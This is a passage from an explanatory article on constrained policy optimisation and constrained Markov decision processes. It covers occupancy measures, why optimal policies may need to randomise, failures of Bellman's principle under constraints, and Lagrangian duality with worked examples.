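# Constrained policy optimisation: maximising expected return under limits on other expected returns

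## The problem: one return to maximise, others to keep within limits

Constrained policy optimisation is a method for choosing how an agent should act when it has one quantity to maximise and several others to keep within limits. For example, a delivery robot may need to finish its rounds quickly without flattening its battery, or a warehouse manager may want low costs without running short of stock too often. The agent follows a policy, which is a rule for picking actions. The task is to find the policy with the highest expected total of the main quantity among those that keep the expected totals of the other quantities within their limits. The idea comes from operations research and optimal control. It has become the prevalent way to state safety requirements in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues,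 *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, 2026).

### States, actions and policies

The usual model of the agent's situation is a Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step t = 0, 1, 2, …, the world is in a state s_t and the agent takes an action a_t. The world then moves at random to a new state, with probabilities P(s′ | s, a) that depend only on the current state and action. This is the Markov property. Earlier events matter only if the state records them, so if past fuel use is to count, the state has to include the fuel level. A reward function r assigns a number r(s, a) to each step, and a starting distribution gives the probability of each first state.

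A stationary policy π assigns each action a probability π(a | s) that depends only on the current state s. The policy can be a table in a small problem, but in a large one it is a function π_θ with adjustable parameters θ. If the function is a neural network, θ is the list of its weights, and choosing a policy means choosing those weights.

Following a policy produces a run of states and actions, s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1 and so on. The return of the run is the sum of its rewards, with later ones discounted: r(s_0, a_0) + γ r(s_1, a_1) + γ² r(s_2, a_2) + …, where the discount factor γ lies below 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its face value. Discounting also keeps an endless sum finite. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the return lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9. Because the first state, the moves of the world and perhaps the policy itself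 are random, the return differs from run to run. The agent maximises its expected value,

J_0(θ) = E[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ],

where E stands for the average over all the runs that π_θ can produce, each weighted by its probability.

### The constrained problem

Now add m further per-step scores g_1, …, g_m, the utility functions. Each has an expected return of its own, J_i(θ) = E[ Σ_t γ^t g_i(s_t, a_t) ], which bears the name constraint return. The whole problem is then:

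maximise J_0(θ) over θ, subject to J_i(θ) ≥ b_i for i = 1, …, m.

The b_i are the thresholds. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) states the problem in this form, in slightly different notation, first over all policies and then over those that a parameter vector θ can express. An MDP with such utilities and thresholds is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), and a policy that meets every threshold is feasible.

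Much of the literature uses costs in place of utilities. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) attaches cost functions C_i to the MDP and requires J_C(θ) ≤ d for each, where d is the limit. Setting g = −C and b = −d turns this into the equivalent utility constraint. Both conventions remain in use: *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) uses a utility, while *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a cost with an upper limit. Requiring a return to equal a given number takes two inequalities, one bounding it from above and one from below.

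The form is general because g can be chosen freely. To limit time spent in an unsafe state, g can be a cost of 1 on every step the agent spends there and 0 otherwise. To limit a gap between two groups, g can count benefits to one group as positive and benefits to the other as negative, so that the expected return is the difference between them. To limit the use of a resource, g can be the amount the agent uses in each step. These cases are common. *Boosted Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes most safety work as bounding expected cumulative costs or risks, and fairness work as often restricting differences in expectation across groups.

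Thresholds are easy to misread because they apply to a discounted total, not to a single step. With utilities between 0 and 1, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, take the threshold b between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). A threshold below that range would exclude no policy, and one above it would exclude them all. Multiplying a threshold by 1 − γ converts it to a discounted average per step. Discounting also makes later costs count for less. At γ = 0.9, a unit of cost on step 20 adds only about 0.12 to the total. This may suit a financial cost, but it is a poor way to measure battery use.

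A constraint binds when the best feasible policy meets it with equality, J_i(θ) = b_i, usually because violating it would allow more reward. A constraint is slack when that policy satisfies it with strict inequality. If the policy that maximises reward alone satisfies every constraint, it also solves the constrained problem. If no policy satisfies them all, the problem has no solution unless the thresholds are relaxed.

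In an MDP without constraints, a single policy can be optimal from every starting state, but with constraints such a policy generally does not exist, as Kallenberg (2013) explains in *Derman's book as inspiration*. The limit applies to an average over runs, so how much cost a policy may incur in one state depends on where runs begin and how often they reach that state. The definition of J_i therefore includes the starting distribution, and a policy that is optimal for one distribution may be infeasible for another.

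### Totals over a run and limits at every moment

Optimal control, the study of how to steer a system over time at the least cost, used constraints of this sort before reinforcement learning did. *Nonlinear and Dynamic Optimization* (Chachuat, 2007) distinguishes two kinds that matter here. An integral constraint, also called isoperimetric, limits a total over the run, ∫ h(t, x(t), u(t)) dt ≤ C, where x is the state, u the control and h the rate at which the limited quantity accumulates. A path constraint must hold at every moment, φ(t, x(t), u(t)) ≤ 0 for all t. A fuel allowance for a journey is an integral constraint, so a driver can make up for heavy fuel use early on by using less later. A speed limit is a path constraint, so driving slowly later does not make up for speeding.

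Chachuat gives the example of a car that starts at rest, must stop at a fixed destination, and has G litres of fuel. The control u(t) is the force from throttle or brake, v(t) is the speed, and the fuel limit is ∫ [k_1 u(t) + k_2 v(t)] dt ≤ G. Since u is negative during braking, the formula counts braking as recovering fuel. The car begins and ends at rest, so the k_1 term integrates to zero, and every way of driving there, careful or reckless, uses k_2 times the distance. Counting only positive u fixes this. The error is harmless in a textbook, but in a CMDP too, a constraint works only to the extent that its per-step score differs between the behaviours the designer wants to separate.

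Adding one state variable for each integral constraint turns the constraint into a condition on the final state alone. Let z(t) be the fuel burnt by time t, so that z(0) = 0 and z grows at the rate h. The allowance then requires z to be at most G on arrival. Wang (2026) teaches this conversion in *Lecture Note for Bounded Controls in Continuous-Time and Control of Several Variables*, and *Multiplier Sensitivity in Isoperimetric Optimal Control* (2026) uses it to derive optimality conditions when the integral must equal a given number.

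The CMDP is the discrete-time, stochastic version of the integral constraint. Its accumulating variable follows z_{t+1} = z_t + γ^t C(s_t, a_t) from z_0 = 0, and the constraint J_C(θ) ≤ d limits the average final value of z over all runs. The car problem had only one possible run, so the total and its average were the same. In a random system the total can vary between runs, so limiting it on every run is stricter than limiting its mean. Extra state variables also help with other kinds of constraint in random systems. *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints* (2015) includes the current constraint threshold in the state, so that an optimal policy can depend on only the present state and that threshold rather than the whole history.

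Some requirements, called path constraints, must hold at every step rather than on average. Kushwaha and colleagues give two examples: the torque limit of a robot arm, where exceeding the limit even once can ruin the hardware, and the minimum distance that a self-driving car must keep from others. One way to fit such constraints into a CMDP is to assign a cost of 1 to each violation and set the limit to 0. Because costs are never negative, the expected total can be zero only if violations have probability zero. This works in theory, but it allows a learning agent no mistakes, and designers often enforce such limits with a separate safety filter that overrides the policy's action.

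### From inventories to neural networks

MDPs date from the late 1940s and 1950s, when operations researchers used them mainly to manage inventories over time, according to the historical notes in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026). In 1960 d'Epenoux showed how to solve the discounted problem by linear programming, the technique of maximising a linear function under linear inequalities. The linear program can be written with variables for how often the agent takes each action in each state, together called the occupancy measure. Every expected return is linear in these variables, so a limit on a second return adds just one more linear inequality.

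Cyrus Derman, at Columbia University, followed this route. His *On Sequential Decisions and Markov Chains* (1962) studied the optimal control of systems with finitely many states and decisions. Kallenberg treats chapter 7 of Derman's 1970 book, on state-action frequencies and problems with constraints, as the starting point for the study of constrained MDPs. Derman and Veinott's *Constrained Markov Decision Chains* (1972) gave an algorithm for minimising long-run average cost under linear constraints on state-action frequencies. The algorithm dropped the assumption, made in earlier solutions, that the system settles into at most one closed group of states under any fixed deterministic rule.

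Kallenberg began doctoral work on linear programming for MDPs under Arie Hordijk at Leiden in 1976, and the two solved the general average-reward case with constraints. The motivating example was a warehouse that must minimise total cost while keeping the shortage below a given number. They found that under long-run averages the best policy may have to be non-stationary, changing its rule over time. A feasible discounted problem, by contrast, always has a stationary optimal policy, which is a good reason for the discounted form's popularity. The 1996 paper *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* sets out that form in full, with one discounted reward to maximise and several inequality constraints on others.

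Eitan Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) became the standard reference. Its publisher, Routledge, describes the task as minimising one cost subject to inequality constraints on the others. The book's applications came mostly from communication networks, where one controller has to trade delay against lost packets and throughput. The worked case listed in its table of contents is flow and service control in a single-server queue.

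Linear programming needs the transition probabilities and at least one variable for every pair of state and action. A walking robot's transition probabilities are not known, and its state is a list of continuous joint angles and velocities, so the pairs cannot be listed in a finite table. Such problems are therefore tackled by searching over θ directly. Ding and colleagues give three reasons for this approach: it works directly on the returns of interest, a neural network can cover a very large state space, and simulated runs can be used to estimate which way to change θ. Achiam and colleagues used such a search to train networks with thousands of parameters on simulated robot locomotion under cost limits. However, the returns are in general not concave in θ and the feasible set need not be convex, so an algorithm that takes only small uphill steps may stop short of the best policy.

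### The two-speed example

In a simple example with a single state, the agent chooses on every step between "fast", which gives reward 2 and cost 1, and "slow", which gives reward 1 and cost 0. The discount factor is 0.9 and the cost limit is d = 3.

With only one state to be in, a stationary policy is a single number, the probability p of choosing "fast". (To put it in terms of an unrestricted parameter, let p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)).) The expected reward per step is 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p, and the expected cost per step is p. The discount weights 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … add up to 10. So

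J_0 = 10(1 + p) and J_C = 10p.

Always going fast gives a return of 20 but a cost of 10, which is over the limit of 3, while always going slow gives a return of 10 at no cost. The cost is 10p, so the policy stays within the limit when p ≤ 0.3. Since J_0 rises with p, the best stationary policy has p = 0.3 (θ ≈ −0.85), with a return of 13 and a cost of exactly 3.

The constraint binds, since raising the limit to 4 would allow p = 0.4 and a return of 14. Once d reaches 10, the agent can go fast all the time, and raising the limit further does not increase the return. If the limit were negative, no policy would be feasible. In utility form, the same constraint is −10p ≥ −3. An equivalent form gives each slow step a score of 1 and each fast step a score of 0, with the threshold b = 7.

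The reward on every step equals the cost plus 1, whichever action the agent picks, so the return of any run is its discounted cost plus 10. Any policy whose expected discounted cost is at most 3 therefore has an expected return of at most 13, even if its choice of action depends on the time or on earlier actions.

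## Why the best policy may have to randomise

The best stationary policy in the two-speed example goes fast on a random 30% of steps. An agent with only one return to maximise never has to act at random. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts, the statistician David Blackwell proved in 1965 that a discounted MDP with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic, meaning it fixes one action for each state. With constraints, there may be no optimal policy of this kind. The reason is easiest to see if we describe a policy by how often the agent takes each action in each state, and set aside its parameters θ for now.

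### Occupancy measures

The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted share of time that the agent spends on each state-action pair:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a).

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. The two-speed example has a single state, so the occupancy of "fast" is p.

The expected score at step t is the sum of Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a) g_i(s, a) over all pairs. Weighting this by γ^t, adding up the steps and swapping the order of the two sums gives

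J_i = (1/(1 − γ)) Σ_{s,a} ρ(s, a) g_i(s, a).

The scores g_i(s, a) are given numbers, so every expected return, including the expected reward, is linear in the occupancies. At p = 0.3 the formula gives J_0 = 10 × (0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1) = 13, as before. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the occupancy measure as useful because it replaces an infinite sum over time with a finite sum over state-action pairs.

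### Why a stationary policy is enough

In principle an agent could base each action on everything that has happened so far. Csaba Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) sets out the argument that it gains nothing by doing so, as far as expected returns go. Take any policy, however complicated, and compute its occupancy measure ρ. Write ρ(s) for the total share of time in state s, and define a stationary policy by

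π′(a | s) = ρ(s, a) / ρ(s),

with any choice at all in states that the agent never visits. The claim is that π′ has the same occupancy measure as the original policy.

The proof is a piece of bookkeeping. Time in a state comes either from runs that begin there or from moves into it, so under any policy

ρ(s) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} ρ(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′),

where μ is the starting distribution. The γ is there because each arrival happens one step after the visit that led to it. Now replace ρ(s′, a′) with ρ(s′) π′(a′ | s′), which is equal to it by the definition of π′. This leaves one linear equation per state, with coefficients that depend only on π′. The state occupancies of π′ satisfy the same equations, and for γ below 1 the equations have exactly one solution. The two policies therefore spend the same share of time in each state and on each action, and all their expected returns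 agree.

However, only the averages have to match. Suppose the agent in the two-speed example tosses a biased coin once, before step 0, then goes fast for ever with probability 0.3 and slow for ever otherwise. The formula converts this into the stationary policy p = 0.3, which has the same expected cost of 3, although with the single coin toss each run has a cost of either 10 or 0.

### The linear program

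The bookkeeping equations, usually called flow equations, also work in the other direction. Any non-negative numbers that satisfy them are the occupancies of some stationary policy, and dividing ρ(s, a) by ρ(s) recovers it. The whole constrained problem then becomes a linear program:

maximise Σ_{s,a} ρ(s, a) r(s, a), subject to

Σ_a ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} ρ(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′) for every state s,

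Σ_{s,a} ρ(s, a) g_i(s, a) ≥ (1 − γ) b_i for i = 1, …, m,

ρ(s, a) ≥ 0 for every pair.

For the two-speed example, this means maximising 2x + y with x + y = 1 and x ≤ 0.3. Standard solvers handle such programs in polynomial time. The program requires all the returns to share one discount factor, because each γ has its own occupancy measure. Szepesvári cites a theorem of Eugene Feinberg that with m states and 2m − 1 constraints, each with a different discount factor, even deciding whether a feasible policy exists is NP-hard.

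The feasible occupancies form a convex set because any weighted average of two of them satisfies the same linear conditions. Paternain and colleagues use this convexity to prove that the duality gap is zero. However, the feasible values of the policy parameters θ need not form a convex set. Suppose an agent meets two doors, one after the other. Stopping at either ends the run, and the agent incurs a cost of 1 only if it goes through both. Let p_1 and p_2 be the probabilities of going through each door, and ignore discounting. The expected cost is p_1 p_2. With a limit of 0.5, the policies (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) are both feasible, but the policy halfway between them, (0.75, 0.75), has an expected cost of 0.5625, which exceeds the limit. If the 1 is a reward instead, (0, 0) earns 0 and (1, 1) earns 1, but the policy halfway between them earns 0.25, which is less than their average of 0.5.

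Averaging the occupancies of "never" and "always" works better. The agent then goes through the first door half the time. Only "always" reaches the second door, so the formula for π′ gives p_2 = 1. The resulting policy (0.5, 1) earns 0.5, the average of the two returns. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves that returns can be non-concave both when θ is a table of probabilities and when a softmax function turns θ into probabilities.

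### How much randomising the constraints require

If a linear program has an optimal solution, it has one with at most as many positive variables as constraints, not counting the conditions ρ ≥ 0. Without limits on other returns, the constraints are the flow equations, one per state. Every state the agent visits needs at least one action with positive occupancy, so each visited state has exactly one, and the policy is deterministic. Each limit on another return allows one more positive variable. With m limits, some optimal policy therefore uses at most m more actions than a deterministic one and randomises in at most m states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves the bound on extra actions for countably infinite state spaces too.

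The flow equations define a polytope whose corners are the deterministic policies. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves this correspondence for long-run averages. A linear objective reaches its maximum at some corner. A limit on a second return cuts through the polytope and creates new corners, which are mixtures of the old ones. In the two-speed example, the polytope is a line segment from "always slow" to "always fast", and the cost limit cuts it at 0.3.

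Slack constraints do not increase the number of deterministic policies the agent needs. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) uses this to tighten the bound on that number for a sensor-scheduling problem with long-run averages. If the binding constraints span r dimensions, the agent needs at most r + 1 deterministic policies and chooses one of them at random, once, at the start.

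A stationary policy that randomises may have to keep randomising forever. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* shows that an agent can avoid this by letting its policy depend on time, because some optimal policy is deterministic and stationary from a certain step onward. In the two-speed example, going fast on steps 0, 1 and 2 uses 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 of the limit of 3, leaving 0.29. Going fast on step 3 would use 0.729, so the agent does it with probability 0.29/0.729, or about 0.40, and goes slow from then on. This uses exactly 3 in expectation, and the agent randomises only once.

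### The best policy can depend on where runs begin

Szepesvári shows the dependence with two states, left and right. In the left state, the agent can stay, which gives a reward and a utility of 0, or move right, which gives a reward of 1 and a utility of −1. In the right state, it can only stay, which gives a reward and a utility of 1. The expected utility must be at least 0. Szepesvári sets γ = 0 to simplify the sums, so only step 0 counts.

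Let β be the probability of starting on the left and p the probability of staying there. The expected reward is then 1 − βp, and the expected utility is β(p − 1) + 1 − β. The agent wants p as small as the constraint allows, which for β of at least 0.5 is

p* = (2β − 1)/β.

At β = 0.75 this gives p* = 0.5/0.75 = 2/3 and an expected reward of 0.5. At β = 0.5 it gives p* = 0, so the agent always moves right and earns 1. The states, actions and scores are the same in both cases. Runs that start on the right produce a surplus of utility, which can offset moves from the left. If a quarter of runs start on the right, their surplus can offset moves in a third of the remaining runs, and if half do, it can offset moves in all of them.

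An agent that uses the policy for the wrong β either breaks the constraint or earns less than it could. Always moving right is optimal at β = 0.5, but at β = 0.75 it gives an expected utility of −0.5, which breaks the constraint. The policy p = 2/3 is feasible at β = 0.5 but earns 2/3 when the agent could earn 1.

Engineers who do not know where runs will begin can still bound the best attainable return. Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, show that this return is a concave function of the starting distribution. In the two-state case it is 1 up to β = 0.5 and 2 − 2β beyond. Because the function is concave, solving each starting state separately and averaging the answers gives a lower bound. At β = 0.75 that bound is 0.25, half the true value, because the constraint must then hold for each starting state separately, so right-hand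 starts cannot offset left-hand ones. A concave function also never rises above its tangents, so the solution for one distribution gives an upper bound for all the others. The tangent at β = 0.75 is 2 − 2β, which is exact at β = 0.5 but gives 1.5 at β = 0.25, where the true value is 1. The tangent bound was the tightest of the three kinds of upper bound that Tercan and Ozay compared numerically, and it requires solving only one CMDP.

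### When the plan looks wrong halfway through

Most methods for solving MDPs rely on Bellman's principle of optimality: from any state the agent reaches, the rest of an optimal plan is also optimal. An algorithm can therefore work backwards from later states to earlier ones. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (Haviv, 1996) gives a constrained problem whose only optimal policy violates the principle.

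*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) gives an example with long-run averages, where the expected share of time in bad states may not exceed 12.5%. Each run has a 50% chance of entering a region with no reward and 20% bad time. Otherwise it reaches a state y, where the agent chooses between option a, with a reward of 10 per step, and option b, with a reward of 20 per step and 10% bad time. Choosing b would bring the average bad time to 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.1) = 15%, so the agent has to choose a. If runs began at y, b would be within the limit. The agent's choice at y therefore depends on a region it can no longer enter.

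Chong and colleagues restore a form of the principle by letting the limit change during a run. The unlucky half of the runs uses up 10 of the 12.5 percentage points. This leaves 2.5 for the half that reaches y, or 5% bad time in each of those runs, and under a 5% limit option a is optimal. The same arithmetic can also loosen a limit absurdly. In another example, a person may be broke for at most 30% of the time on average and has a small chance of winning a lottery. Losers who spend carefully are broke 20% of the time. If 1% of people win, the limit left for winners is 1,020% of their time, so they face no effective limit and the optimal policy is to squander the prize.

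Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, found the same behaviour in problems where the agent cannot fully observe its state. A rover has to cross a cave by one of two tunnels. Tunnel A offers more reward but has an even chance of being rocky, and rocks do 10 units of damage to the wheels. Tunnel B is clear. The limit on expected damage is 5. In a simplified version, the rover gets a noisy observation of tunnel A on the way, after which the expected damage is either 8 or 2, with equal probability. The optimal policy takes A whatever the rover observes, because the average of 5 is within the limit. In half of all runs, the rover therefore drives on with an expected damage of 8, although it could still take the safe tunnel. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". Banning randomisation would not prevent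 it, because this policy is already deterministic. Re-planning on the way does not reliably help either. In the example, a rover that sets out for A and then re-plans earns less than one that chose B from the start.

Haviv proposed requiring the limit to hold on every run with probability one. In Haviv's example this leaves no feasible policy, because half of the runs exceed the limit by chance alone. Chong and colleagues would constrain only what the agent's decisions can affect, which makes b the right choice at y. Ho and colleagues instead require, at every point of a run, that the cost so far plus the expected cost still to come stays within the limit. Bellman's principle then holds again, and some deterministic policy is always optimal, provided that at least one policy satisfies the rule. However, the rover has to give up some reward. The original policy is therefore the right one for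 an operator with a thousand rovers and one repair budget, but probably not for the owner of a single rover.

### Doing without randomness

Randomising can also be hard to justify to the people affected. Szepesvári gives the example of a website where a die decides what each customer sees. Controlled pseudorandom numbers would make the choices reproducible, but customers would still not know why they got one page and someone else got another. Another example, from *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024), is a self-driving car that changes lanes at random.

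A designer might therefore look for the best deterministic stationary policy. Feinberg (2000), in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles*, proved that finding it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. The proof uses the problem of deciding whether a network of one-way roads has a Hamiltonian cycle, which is a round trip that visits every town exactly once.

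In Szepesvári's version of the reduction, the towns are the states and the roads out of a town are its actions. The agent starts in one town and scores 1 each time it leaves that town, and 0 otherwise. A deterministic policy always takes the same road out of each town, so the agent either never comes back to the start or comes back every k steps, for some fixed k. In the second case, the return is 1/(1 − γ^k). With N towns, a return of 1/(1 − γ^N) means that the agent comes back after N steps, having visited every town once. Two constraints, an upper and a lower bound, force the return to equal that value. Deciding whether a deterministic policy can satisfy both is therefore the same as deciding whether such a tour exists.

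Randomised policies avoid this difficulty because they can achieve the target return without visiting every town. For example, with γ = 0.5 and four towns, the target is 16/15. If three of the towns form a loop and the fourth is a dead end where the agent stays for ever, the network has no Hamiltonian cycle. Going round the loop gives a return of 8/7 and entering the dead end gives 1, so following the loop policy with probability 7/15 and the dead-end policy otherwise gives an expected return of exactly 16/15.

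The hardness result applies to finding exact solutions. For problems with a fixed number of steps and a single constraint on expected cost, McMahan gives an algorithm that finds nearly optimal deterministic policies in polynomial time, if the policy may depend on more than the current state. The algorithm looks for the lowest-cost policy that earns a required reward. It includes the reward still to be earned in the state, and rounds these amounts to keep the number of states manageable. With two or more constraints, even finding a feasible deterministic policy is NP-hard.

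In the two-speed example, the only feasible policy that is both deterministic and stationary is "always slow", which returns 10, while randomising achieves 13. But a deterministic schedule that depends on time can also achieve 13. The agent goes fast on step t whenever the cost, 0.9^t, fits into what remains of the limit. It goes fast on steps 0, 1 and 2, which leaves 0.29. The next step whose cost fits is step 12, at about 0.282, followed by step 47, at about 0.007, which brings the total cost to 2.9995. Steps 73 and 96 come next, and the sequence continues indefinitely.

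The total converges to exactly 3. Whenever the agent skips a step, the amount left is less than that step's cost, 0.9^t, and the later steps could together use up nine times that cost. The amount left therefore never exceeds what the later steps can use up, which shrinks to zero. (The argument works for any γ of at least 0.5.) The return is always the discounted cost plus 10, so the schedule earns 13, the most that any feasible policy can earn. In this example, the agent needs to randomise only if its policy has to be stationary.

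The schedule and the random policy still behave very differently, since in the first hundred steps the schedule goes fast seven times and the random policy about thirty. A schedule also needs enough steps over which to vary its action. In Szepesvári's two-state case only step 0 counts, so at β = 0.75 the best deterministic policy of any kind earns 0.25, half of what randomising earns.

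## Prices on constraints and the duality gap

Most reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a single return and cannot enforce a limit on a second one. A standard solution in optimisation is to let the agent break the limits but subtract a penalty from its return when it does. The agent then maximises a single quantity, and the remaining problem is to find the right prices, which set the size of the penalties. The duality gap is the difference between the best value found this way and the best value achievable under the constraints. In a CMDP, the gap is zero if the agent may use any policy, but it can be positive if the agent must choose from a restricted class.

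### The Lagrangian, the dual function and the dual problem

Give each constraint a price λ_i ≥ 0, its Lagrange multiplier. The Lagrangian adds to the expected return each constraint's margin multiplied by its price:

L(π, λ) = J_0(π) + Σ_i λ_i (J_i(π) − b_i).

At a price of 5, a policy that misses its threshold by 2 units loses 10, and one that beats it by 2 units gains 10. For a cost with limit d, the added term is λ(d − J_C). In the two-speed example, the Lagrangian of the policy that goes fast with probability p is

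L(p, λ) = 10(1 + p) + λ(3 − 10p) = 10 + 3λ + 10(1 − λ)p.

The dual function gives the highest Lagrangian that any policy can reach at given prices, D(λ) = max_π L(π, λ). The thresholds add only a constant, so computing D(λ) means solving an ordinary MDP with the single reward r + Σ_i λ_i g_i. In the two-speed example, going fast is worth its price when λ is below 1, and going slow is better when λ is above 1. Hence

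D(λ) = 10 + 3λ + 10·max(0, 1 − λ).

This is 20 at λ = 0, where breaking the limit carries no penalty. It falls to 13 at λ = 1, then rises, reaching 16 at λ = 2, because the agent goes slow and gets credit for the 3 units of cost it leaves unused.

Each value of D is an upper bound on P*, the best return of any feasible policy. A feasible policy has no negative margins, so its Lagrangian is at least its return, and D(λ) is at least as large as that. For example, D(0.5) = 16.5 shows that no feasible policy can earn more than 16.5. The dual problem is to find the lowest of these bounds:

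D* = min D(λ) over λ ≥ 0.

In the two-speed example, D* is 13, attained at λ = 1. The policy p = 0.3 is feasible and earns 13, so the duality gap D* − P* is zero.

The dual problem has one variable per constraint, even if the policy is a network with millions of weights. It is also always convex, because L is linear in λ for a fixed policy and the maximum of linear functions is convex. Moving downhill from any starting prices therefore leads to the lowest bound.

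*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* describes the original problem as a min-max problem, which can be read as a game. The agent picks a policy, and an opponent then picks the prices that minimise L. If the policy misses a threshold, the opponent can lower L without limit by raising the price on that constraint. If the policy meets every threshold, the opponent does best by setting the price to zero on any constraint with room to spare, so L equals J_0. The agent's best result is therefore P*. In the dual problem the opponent moves first and the agent replies, so the duality gap is the advantage of moving second.

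### What a price measures

The optimal price, λ, is the return the agent gains for each extra unit of cost it is allowed. In the two-speed example, the best return is 10 + d for any limit d between 0 and 10, so the optimal λ is 1. Beyond d = 10, the constraint is slack and the optimal λ is 0.

The price applies to small changes in the limit. For large changes, it gives an upper bound on the gain. Raising the limit from 3 to 15 can add at most 12 to the return, and it adds only 7 because the agent is already going fast all the time at d = 10.

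*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) tested this reading in a simulation. An agent had to reach a goal in a square field while avoiding five obstacles, with a required safety level of 0.999 for each. After training, the lowest price was 1.128, for a round obstacle in the middle of the field that the agent could easily go around. The highest was 2.835, for a rectangle near the goal that forced a long detour. When the researchers removed one obstacle at a time and retrained the agent, removing the rectangle raised the reward most and removing the round obstacle raised it least. With a single price of 1.128 for every obstacle, the agent fell short of the required safety, while a single price of 2.835 kept it safe but produced less reward than separate prices did.

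### Why the gap is zero

Paternain and colleagues proved that a CMDP has no duality gap if its rewards and utilities are bounded and Slater's condition holds. Slater's condition requires at least one policy that stays strictly within every limit. In the two-speed example, "always slow" is such a policy because its cost is 0 and the limit is 3.

The proof uses the perturbation function P(ξ), which is the best return when every threshold b_i becomes b_i + ξ_i. Positive ξ_i tighten the constraints, and P(0) = P*. In the two-speed example, tightening by ξ changes the limit from 3 to 3 − ξ, so P(ξ) = 13 − ξ for ξ between −7 and 3. For ξ below −7, P(ξ) stays at 20. For ξ above 3, no policy is feasible, and P(ξ) is set to minus infinity.

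The first step mixes two policies. Let π_1 be the best policy for thresholds shifted by ξ¹ and π_2 the best for thresholds shifted by ξ². A policy's occupancy measure gives the discounted share of time it spends on each state-action pair. The set of occupancy measures is convex, so some policy π_w has the average of the occupancy measures of π_1 and π_2, with weights w and 1 − w. Every return is linear in the occupancy measure, so each return of π_w is the same weighted average of the returns of π_1 and π_2. The proof uses bounded rewards here to swap the infinite sum over time with the expectation.

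The second step shows that P is concave. The policy π_w meets thresholds shifted by wξ¹ + (1 − w)ξ², and the best policy for those thresholds does at least as well. Therefore

P(wξ¹ + (1 − w)ξ²) ≥ w P(ξ¹) + (1 − w) P(ξ²).

The last step goes from concavity to a zero gap. Paternain and colleagues cite a standard theorem for it, but the argument is short. A concave function lies below a straight line that touches it at any chosen point, and the line has a finite slope if the point is strictly inside the region where the function is finite. At the edge of that region, the only such line may be vertical. Slater's condition puts ξ = 0 strictly inside, because all the thresholds can then rise a little without making the problem infeasible. There are therefore finite numbers λ*_i such that, for every ξ,

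P(ξ) ≤ P* − Σ_i λ*_i ξ_i.

None of them is negative, since loosening a constraint cannot lower the best return. Now take any policy π, feasible or not, and let ξ_i = J_i(π) − b_i, so that π exactly meets the shifted thresholds. Its return is at most P(ξ), which gives

J_0(π) ≤ P* − Σ_i λ*_i (J_i(π) − b_i).

Moving the sum to the left gives L(π, λ*) ≤ P*. This holds for every policy π, so D(λ*) ≤ P*. The dual function is never below P*, so D(λ*) = P*.

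The proof does not require returns to be concave in the policy's action probabilities. The two-door problem therefore also has no duality gap, even though averaging two of its feasible policies gave an infeasible one.

Slater's condition also limits how high the optimal price can be. "Always slow" has a Lagrangian of 10 + 3λ, which cannot exceed D(λ). At the optimal price D is 13, so λ* is at most (13 − 10)/3 = 1, which is its exact value in this example. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) gives a general bound for returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If some policy beats every threshold by φ, the optimal prices add up to at most 1/φ, which allows very high prices when φ is small.

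If no policy meets the cost limit with a margin, the optimal prices may have no upper bound. When the limit in the two-speed example is 0, as when a designer forbids all violations, only "always slow" is feasible and Slater's condition fails. The dual function becomes 10 + 10·max(0, 1 − λ), which has its minimum of 10 at every λ ≥ 1, so an algorithm searching for the optimal price has no unique value to converge to. The duality gap is still zero, as it is for any feasible CMDP with finitely many states and actions, because such a problem can be written as a linear program.

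Uncertainty about the transition probabilities can create a duality gap when the designer wants each return to be good enough under the worst of several possible models. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a positive gap, in which an unknown probability lies between a lower and an upper value. The gap disappears when the two values are equal. The first step of the proof fails in such problems because a worst-case return is the minimum over several models, so it is no longer linear in one occupancy measure.

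### Policies with parameters

The theorem applies to optimisation over all possible policies, but an algorithm searches only those that its parameters θ can represent. Let P*_θ be the best feasible return among these policies, and let D*_θ be the value of the dual problem when the maximum in D(λ) is taken over them.

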